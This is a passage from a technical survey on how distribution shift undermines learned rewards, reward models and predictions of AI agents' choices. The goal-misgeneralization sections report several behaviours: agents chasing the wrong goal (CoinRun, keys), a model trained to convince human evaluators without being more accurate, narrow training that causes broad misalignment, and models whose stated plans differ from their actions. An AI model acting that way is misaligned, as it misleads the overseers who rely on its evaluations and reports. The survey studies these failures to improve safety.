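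The gamble shows why the size of the change in probabilities doesn't matter. Rewards with M = 1,000 and M = −1,000 are equivalent at 50%, but at 49% the gamble's mean is −19 under the first and 21 under the second. The first makes the sure 0.5 far better than the gamble and the second makes it far worse, so the distance between the rewards is 1. If the probabilities changed less, a larger M would have the same effect. More generally, one can add a huge multiple of some redistribution to a reward, or subtract it. The two resulting rewards are equivalent under the old dynamics, but under the new ones the redistribution no longer averages out and dominates both rewards in opposite directions.

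A larger change in dynamics can do this with modest rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal chance, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any rightward move and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, every move is straight, and the second reward favours going left.

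The same two theorems hold for a change in the discount factor, as long as the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Suppose going straight to a goal earns 1, while a detour earns 0.5 on its first step and 0 on its second. Shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 100 at the midpoint changes the detour's rewards to 90.5 and −100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is still worth 90.5 − 0.9 × 100 = 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.89, it is worth 90.5 − 89 = 1.5, so an agent maximizing the shaped reward wrongly chooses the detour over the direct route, which is worth 1.

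These are worst-case results, and an algorithm won't necessarily learn such an extreme reward. Many algorithms favour simple or small rewards, and 1 and 1 is simpler than 51 and −49. If the true reward is probably simple too, the learned one will probably be close to it, but the demonstrations can't confirm that assumption. Limiting the size of rewards also helps. If nobody could plausibly value X and Y more than 20 points apart, M is at most 10, and the preference stays the same after the shift to 49%.

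### Learning from two different environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove much of the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which rules out redistribution among successor states. The demonstrators maximize reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. Shaping is still possible, but it must use the next state's potential averaged over the environment's dynamics, so a change that counts as shaping in one environment usually doesn't in another. If the only changes that count as shaping in both are constants added to every reward, two perfectly observed demonstrators, one in each environment, determine the reward up to such a constant, which never affects a ranking.

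Perfect observation is unrealistic, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-state example to show how much this matters. The demonstrator earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, every action has a 75% chance of leading to state 0. In the second, the chance is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Because the actions have little or no effect on the next state, the demonstrator chooses almost at random in both environments. The exact opposite of the true reward therefore fits the behaviour almost perfectly.

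If β is 0.01, for instance, a demonstrator who wants to reach state 1 avoids the special action about 50.2% of the time, and one who wants to stay in state 0 avoids it about 49.8% of the time. Telling them apart with 95% reliability takes more than 100,000 observed choices, although in principle enough choices in the second environment would distinguish them for any β above zero.

Now suppose an agent trained on the reversed reward enters an environment where one action keeps it in state 0 and the other takes it to state 1 for good. At each step in state 0 it stays there about 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses about 4.81 of the roughly 16.2 that the best policy would earn, counting the bonus for unpredictability. (The formula printed for this environment names the wrong state, which would make the loss about 1.14.)

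A yes-or-no test of whether two environments differ is therefore not enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference with principal angles, which extend the angle between two planes to higher dimensions. The shaping changes available in each environment form a flat space, like a plane. Two planes that meet along a line, like the pages of an open book, share the direction of that line, so their first principal angle is zero. The second is the angle between the pages. For two environments, the shared direction corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, and the second angle θ measures how well the pair separates the true reward from other candidate rewards.

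Suppose that under the learned reward, each demonstrator's behaviour is within e of optimal. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on the learned reward loses at most

e / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under the true reward, where η and σ are constants of the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. In the two-state example θ shrinks in proportion to β, so nearly perfect fits guarantee very little.

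The constants can also make the bound useless. For the most common kind of unpredictability bonus, the formula grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of weight 1, it multiplies e by more than 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge their constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved. In more encouraging experiments, they learned rewards from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one with wind from the north and the other from the east, and tested those rewards with a south wind and with the action controls shifted. The rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger, which made the two training environments more different.

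They also prove a local guarantee for a single demonstrator. If the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is φ, the loss is at most

(2/η) × the larger of 2e/σ and D² sin²φ

where D is the greatest possible distance between two rewards in the set that the algorithm considers. This may look inconsistent with the theorem of Skalse and Abate that any change in dynamics permits total disagreement. The difference is the limit on rewards. With D fixed, a small enough change in dynamics does little harm, just as the gamble stays preferred when M is at most 10. With no limit on D, the guarantee disappears.

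### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

Demonstrations usually need a skilled person, but the environment can be easy to change. For example, a robotics lab can change the weight of an object that an operator moves by remote control. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) gives a method for choosing which environment dynamics to collect demonstrations in.

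The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then estimates how informative each environment would be for further demonstrations. An environment is informative if the demonstrator's behaviour there would change noticeably with some aspect of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The algorithm requests the next demonstration in the most informative environment, updates its estimate of the reward and repeats.

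After N demonstrations, the worst loss across the available environments is at most about

(d × k) / N

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal, and d reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If the algorithm kept visiting the environments in turn, the guarantee would have the number of environments in place of k, so the active method gains most when there are many redundant environments.

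For environments outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be learned from any of the available ones. For example, if a demonstrator can never reach a certain room in any available environment, the demonstrations provide no evidence of how valuable that room is.

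Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version without the warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. This fivefold reduction is the largest they report, but their theorems don't cover that version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator wandering at random in such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than another.

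They also trained on sets of ten randomly generated environments and tested on 1,000 new ones. The table shows the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, while in the unevenly varied sets some environments were nearly identical to others.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
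| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With evenly varied environments, the active method had almost no advantage over taking turns. More surprisingly, the last two rows show that when all the demonstrations came from one environment, copying the actions led to smaller losses than learning a reward. The usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than copied behaviour. But a reward learned in one environment can mislead an agent that optimizes for it in another, and copying avoids this problem because a copied policy doesn't optimize for a reward.

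In all these experiments, simulated demonstrators behaved as the algorithm assumed, and the environments were small enough to list every state. The results show how the choice of environment matters when the other assumptions hold.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models learn rewards from comparisons. People, or another model, see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, usually by fitting the formula

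probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so an answer that leads by 2 points should win about 88% of the time. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, and guessing gives 50%.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine how answers to different prompts compare, because adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. This doesn't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt, but a reward model's average score can rise or fall when the mix of prompts changes, even if the answers are just as good.

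In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured separately how unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses affected an English-language reward model. The model judged summaries of texts, and the researchers translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

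| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. The researchers then replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the responses. With light changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration recovered. The model's confidence was least reliable on responses that still looked fairly normal. The study covers one small model, and heavy changes may also have altered which response was better.

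Later reward models are more capable but can still be sensitive to wording. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways that should not change which answer is better. Accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below 50%. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust to other kinds of change as well. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to prompts that ask for different styles of answer. Five models built on well-known open language models averaged between 63% and 70%.

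Sensitivity to wording depends partly on how a model computes its reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer. An implicit one uses the probability that the language model gives the answer, relative to its probability before training:

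r = β ln(probability after training / probability before training)

where β is a fixed positive number. The researchers trained both kinds to prefer four phrases that express agreement over four that express disagreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on those phrases. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

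Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the reward. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so raising an explicit reward for one phrase also raises it for others with a similar meaning. Raising an implicit reward makes particular words more probable, which can lower the probability of alternatives that would fit in the same place, even if they mean the same. The test with these phrases was extreme, with only eight responses in training. In larger experiments, explicit models still did better on paraphrases and translations, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

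### Strong models trained on weak labels

As language models improve, people may become unable to judge their answers reliably. Researchers study this problem with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models trained this way work on preference datasets other than the one they were trained on. It uses three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from a dataset's original labels, then labelled more of its examples to train models with 8 billion.

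The table shows accuracy for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, one of the helpfulness datasets, and tested on two others without further training. Confidence-based training reinforces the strong model's own confident judgements. SEAM has the strong model write reasons that help the weak model choose its labels. ANCHOR, which Le and colleagues propose, penalizes the strong model when its internal representations drift far from where they were before training.

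| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Strong model, plain weak labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong model, confidence-based | 71.9% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| Strong model, SEAM | 58.4% | 62.9% | 70.1% |
| Strong model, ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ranking on HelpSteer3 poorly predicted the ranking on Anthropic Helpful. SEAM was the worst model on the first dataset and the best on the second. Training on plain weak labels beat confidence-based training by almost 4 points on HelpSteer3 but lost to it by more than 6 on Anthropic Helpful.

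Weak labels caused only a small part of the drop in score. On average across all the datasets, a strong model trained on a different dataset's original labels scored 5.22 points lower than one trained on the dataset being tested. Using plain weak labels lowered the score by a further 1.15 points, and using ANCHOR lowered it by only a further 0.23. So with plain weak labels, about 82% of the total gap of 6.37 points would have remained even if the weak model had labelled everything correctly.

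It's unclear how much of the 5.22 points comes from mistakes about one fixed set of preferences. The datasets differ in their prompts, their answer lengths, and who decided which answer was better. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People labeled Anthropic's data by choosing between two answers, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Some pairs might have received the opposite label in another dataset, so the shift may include a change in what counts as correct.

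ANCHOR didn't always help. A Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. Le and colleagues mainly measured how well the models rank fixed pairs of answers. In a small test of practical use, reward models had to pick the best of four answers, and those trained with ANCHOR were right 2.2 points more often than those trained on plain weak labels. The researchers did not train a language model on the learned reward and left that to future work.

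### When training changes what the reward model sees

Training a language model on a learned reward shifts the distribution of its answers even if the prompts stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the process. The reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an earlier policy wrote, but the language model then changes its answers to earn more reward. The original comparisons may provide little evidence about the quality of these new answers. For example, if longer answers usually won, the language model can learn to write ever longer ones, including some that are no better. A reward model's accuracy on the original answers doesn't show how accurately it will score the new ones.

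*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate partway through a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. These models tended to overestimate that likelihood, especially when a weaker language model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Standard corrections, fitted on ordinary problems, typically failed on competition mathematics. Training the reward models further on examples with measured success rates worked much better.

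Calibration can also fail during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) used a reward model calibrated on a small labelled set to train a language model on 1,758 problems that the language model had mostly failed before. The reward model gave the new answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% of them were, so the average reward would have overstated the language model's accuracy on these problems by 11 percentage points. The language model still improved, though by less than when an answer key supplied the reward.

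## Can an agent's past behaviour predict its choices in a new environment?

An agent can choose badly in a new environment even if its training reward was correct. To anticipate this, a developer might infer which beliefs and goals would explain the agent's past choices and use them to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much this method can predict. They found that past choices are often compatible with opposite choices in the new environment. Experiments with trained agents show that some do make the wrong choice there.

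### Beliefs as a causal model

Bellot and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that calculates its value from other variables and hidden factors. To find the effect of an intervention, one replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. For example, people tend to turn the heating on in cold weather, so the two would be correlated in records. But fixing the heating at "on" in a causal model warms the house without changing the weather.

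The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model, which may differ from reality. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that plays the role of reward. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded, meaning its model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every decision in the training environment. This is plausible after long training. However, two models that agree about the training environment can still disagree about what happens when something in it changes.

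The preference gap between two decisions in the new environment is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated with the agent's model. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the agent will not choose the second decision. An agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

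### Two treatments and five kinds of patient

In an example from the paper, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Each patient has a blood pressure reading of 1 or 0 and belongs to one of five equally likely kinds, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart.

| Kind of patient | Reading | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
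| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Now suppose the system will treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's reading to 1. Kinds 1 and 4 already had that reading, so the training data cover them. Treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 works for one. But the data don't show how kinds 2, 3 and 5 would respond with a reading of 1. Bellot and colleagues give two models that reproduce the training data exactly and lead to opposite choices:

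| Agent's model | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Treatment 1 works for at least 40% of patients (kinds 1 and 4) and at most 100%. Treatment 0 works for at least 20% (kind 4) and at most 80%, because it fails for kind 1. Treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the reverse difference could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both are negative, the observer can't exclude either treatment.

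The paper's first theorem generalizes this calculation. Suppose the new environment fixes some condition, and the agent also observes a context, such as the patient's age. For a given decision, let a be the training probability that the condition and the context both hold, r the average utility in those cases, and u the probability that the condition does not hold. The decision's expected utility in the new environment is then between

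ra / (a + u) and (ra + u) / (a + u)

The observer can exclude a decision if and only if its highest possible utility is below the lowest possible utility of some other decision. The medical example has no further context, so a is 0.4 and u is 0.6.

The result depends heavily on how common the condition was in training. If the agent's decisions affect neither the condition nor the context, excluding a decision requires

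a × (difference in average utility) > u

With no further context, the condition must therefore have held in more than half of training, even if one decision always succeeded under it and the other always failed. In the medical example, the success rates at a reading of 1 are 100% and 50%, so more than two thirds of patients would need that reading. Context makes the requirement stricter. If a context covers 10% of patients, the condition must hold for more than 90% of all patients before the observer can exclude anything in that context.

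### Information that narrows the range

Training in several environments can make an agent's choices easier to predict. Suppose the new environment fixes both the reading and the patient's diet at 1. In ordinary training, both are 1 for 30% of patients, and for them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Now suppose the agent is also grounded in a trial that fixed everyone's diet at 1. In that trial, 60% of patients had a reading of 1, and for them treatment 1 again always worked and treatment 0 never did. The lowest possible gap rises to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the observer can exclude treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues' second theorem gives the general formula, and they prove that adding environments never loosens the bound.

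The third theorem shows that if an agent knows some variable will behave differently but not how, the observer can never exclude any decision. In the medical example, the change might flip every patient's reading. Each patient would then have the reading they did not have in training, so the data would not limit any outcome, and the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

Data on deployment inputs restore some of the lost information. Suppose the agent and the observer learn that 90% of patients in an older population have a reading of 1, up from 40% in training. Out of every 100 patients, at least 30 of the original 40 must still have that reading. In the worst case for treatment 1, it works for those 30 and fails for the 60 new to the group, a success rate of 33%. Treatment 0 could work for as many as 80 of the 90. The gap for patients with a reading of 1 is then about −0.55, which is better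 than −1 but still negative.

The fourth theorem gives a formula for this kind of shift. The version in the main text has a sign error, but the one in the appendix gives the right number. The formula is not always as tight as possible. For example, it gives −1 for the gap in favour of treatment 0, while counting patients gives −0.89.

Causal knowledge can narrow the range much further. Suppose patients belong to two observable groups, and within each group no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Among patients with a reading of 1, the groups are equally large, treatment 0 works for 20% of one and 80% of the other, and treatment 1 works for everyone. The second drug might change the groups' sizes, but 20% of all patients were already in each group with a reading of 1, so neither group can fall below 20%. Treatment 0 therefore works for at most 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%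 of patients. Treatment 1's advantage is at least 0.32, so a grounded agent will choose it. This prediction holds only if the agent's own model also contains the causal assumption.

### The cost of weaker assumptions

A real agent's beliefs are unlikely to match its training environment perfectly, and its goal may differ from the one its developers measure. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example to allow for these differences.

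| Assumption | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, reading fixed at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that agrees with recovery at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Unspecified change to the reading | −1 | −1 |

The second row allows the probability of any event to be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these values by sampling possible beliefs, which can miss the worst one. Solving the same formula exactly gives −0.6 and −0.9.

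In the third row, the agent maximizes its own measure of health instead of actual recovery. The assumption is that when a patient recovers, this measure indicates health at least 90% of the time. The lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. This formula can never give a positive number, so the observer can't exclude any decision, however much training data there is. To do so, the observer would also need a limit on how often the measure indicates health in patients who have not recovered.

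### Agents that pursued the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun with the coin at the far right, then moved it. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had apparently learned only to move right, which their training scores could not have shown.

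Test scores can also make this mistake look like partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only show that the standard agent was better at avoiding hazards. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization partly by low reward without specifying how low, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

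An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

More varied training usually helps, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese near the top-right corner, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear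 was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one to make up about 10% of the total in two environments, and about 1% in a third.

These shares are far below the one half that the first theorem requires. One reason is that the theorem allows for hidden factors that affect both the condition and the outcome, which a level generator rules out by placing coins at random. The other is that the theorem covers every model that fits the data, while training produces only some of them. The experiments are useful evidence of what one kind of training tends to produce, but not a guarantee.

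Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a method in which an adversary chooses the training levels where the agent has the most regret. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on the rare levels that distinguish the two goals, so the adversary looks for these levels. They proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also achieves a return within ε of the best under any distribution over the same levels.

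In practice the adversary has to find those levels and estimate regret correctly. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. But in a keys-and-chests task, one version did worse than ordinary training because its regret estimates were biased.

### Equal scores from different computations

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their outputs in essentially different ways. The networks may then behave differently on new inputs, so performance tests alone can't assure us that a widely used system is safe.

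Training may even favour a simple solution that performs slightly worse than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from Bayesian statistics, which weighs possible solutions by how well they explain the data. With n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × (average loss) + λ ln n

where loss measures error and λ measures complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a λ that is 10 higher than that of a simple but wrong one, and an average loss that is 0.01 lower. The wrong solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples. If the examples that distinguish the two were ten times rarer, the difference in loss would be 0.001, and the wrong solution would win until there were about 117,000. Developers don't train networks by exact Bayesian inference, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

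### Predicting goals from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training and past behaviour predict which goals it will pursue. They trained 298 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents had a second training stage with a different object. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

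Agents kept some of their attraction to features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second object's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target.

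For example, suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross then starts at 2, so further training adds 1 to red and 1 to cross. If the first object had been a blue diamond, cross would have gained 2.

In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all the agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Its predictions were imperfect, and a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well.

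A preference for shape over colour may not carry over to other tasks. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze. Their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies used the same training algorithm, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history.

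### Wrong goals in language models

Language models are harder to test for wrong goals because nobody can list every goal that would explain their answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues give an example with two such goals in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Developers use an engineer's labels to train a model to say whether code is correct. The model could learn to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer's labels were all correct in training, both goals earn full reward. They lead to different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

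Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable agents may produce either kind. If the engineer's mistakes during training followed a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent would predict the engineer's answers instead of giving the correct ones, because that earns more reward. The first result does not show how often training would go wrong, since real methods favour some solutions over others.

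The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making the answers more accurate. The report classifies this as goal misspecification, in which the training reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct and the agents still learned the wrong goal.

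Brown and Young cite a January 2026 *Nature* paper by Betley and colleagues showing that narrow additional training can make a language model misaligned well beyond the trained task. For agents built on language models, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned goal can affect many actions in a long task before anyone notices. Process reward models may catch errors in single steps, but the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that they would detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

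### Do real agents maximize utility?

To make their predictions, Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent has one consistent model and one utility function. Brown and Young's results give this assumption some support. For each agent, they assigned every object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, because each agent had earned reward for only one or two objects.

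Other behaviour fits the assumption less well. The CoinRun agents had two components, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the second component gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agents kept going through the wall in all 114 cases where they reached it. The two components had learned different wrong goals from the same training. In the task with keys and chests, some agents spent the rest of a run trying to collect the pictures of keys in their own inventory display.

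Bellot and colleagues partly allow for such lapses. If an agent reliably prefers the better option only when the gap between options is larger than some threshold, the observer can exclude a decision only when the lowest possible gap is above that threshold. But this requires a consistent model, and it doesn't cover an agent trained to follow a fixed rule regardless of utility. An agent that doesn't meet the assumption could still make a decision that the theorems exclude. The negative results hold even without the assumption, because the observer then has to consider more possible agents.

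More capable agents might fit the assumption better. Friedl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent acting optimally under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. An observer who knew that structure could then work out the agent's beliefs. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so the observer would still not know whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level. The observer could ask a language model what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues caution that its answer may not match its actions.

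## Which assumptions allow a score to be carried to deployment?

An evaluator without labels from deployment has to assume something about the shift, because the same unlabelled data are consistent with many deployment scores. A strong assumption narrows these to a single score, and a weaker one narrows them to a range. Evaluators can check parts of most assumptions without deployment labels, but checking the most important part usually requires at least a few.

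### Reweighting the test

The most common assumption is covariate shift with overlap, which means that only the frequencies of the tested kinds of scenario change. Write E(θ) and D(θ) for the probability of scenario θ in evaluation and in deployment. Then

V(π; D) = sum of D(θ) × V(π; θ) over all scenarios

= sum of E(θ) × [D(θ) / E(θ)] × V(π; θ)

= average of w(θ) × V(π; θ) over scenarios drawn from E

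where w(θ) = D(θ) / E(θ). The second line multiplies and divides by E(θ), which is possible only if E(θ) is above zero wherever D(θ) is. The last line is an average over test scenarios, so an evaluator can estimate it by multiplying each test result by its weight w. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

In the two-agent example, the mix changes from 90% routine and 10% conflict scenarios to 60% and 40%. Each routine run therefore gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667, and each conflict run gets 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Agent A's corrected score is 0.9 × 0.667 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.30 = 0.690, and agent B's is 0.848, both of which match the true deployment returns.

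The correction makes the score less precise, because a few runs now count for a lot. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For 900 routine runs and 100 conflict runs, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the 1,000 runs are about as informative as 500 runs drawn from the deployment mix. If only 1% of the test scenarios had been conflicts, the equivalent number would be about 61. The formula is a rule of thumb, since it ignores the results. If each run is a pass or a fail, the 100 conflict runs account for about 95% of the sampling variance in A's corrected score. An evaluator who knew the deployment mix in advance could test on 600 routine and 400 conflict scenarios, which would cut the standard error from 0.019 to 0.011.

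Real scenarios differ in many features, not just one. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, proved that describing scenarios with more features never raises the effective sample size. If ten independent features each shifted from a 90/10 split to a 60/40 split, each shift would halve the effective sample size, reducing it from 1,000 runs to about one. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend reducing the number of features before weighting. But the corrected score will be wrong if a discarded feature affects the score and its frequency has changed in a way the remaining features don't capture. A compromise described in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is to weight only slices of the data in which a shift would affect the model's errors.

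The same paper points out that the population and the quality of the data can change together. For example, a hospital might start to see older patients and also buy a blood-pressure monitor that reads too high. Weights based on the recorded readings would treat the monitor's error as a real change in patients' health.

Evaluators can check for a lack of overlap by looking for deployment scenarios unlike any in the test. They need labels to check that outcomes have stayed the same. With 200 labelled deployment runs, they would probably notice if A's true score were 0.10 below the predicted 0.690, but not if it were 0.03 below.

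### Weights for language models

Few long prompts occur twice, so evaluators can't count how often each one appears in the test and in deployment. They usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and estimate weights from that. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that this can miss changes in relevant facts that are outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, and in facts that are in the text but get lost in the conversion.

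They tested the method by using the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems to predict its scores on altered versions. They expected the model to have seen the original problems in training. One altered set changed only surface details, such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The prediction combined importance weights with a second model that estimated the score from the text. This "doubly robust" method is correct if either component is. The predicted scores were too high for both sets, and the error was larger when the reasoning had changed.

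Checking the effective sample size would not have alerted the evaluators. With most of the simpler language tools that Lin and colleagues used to compute weights, the average squared weight was close to 1 even for the problems that needed different reasoning, which corresponds to an effective sample size near 100%. The weights were nearly equal because the representations barely distinguished the two sets of problems, despite the important difference between them. A high effective sample size is therefore reassuring only if the features capture what changed.

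Lin and colleagues propose adding a margin for whatever the representation misses:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + s × σ × ν

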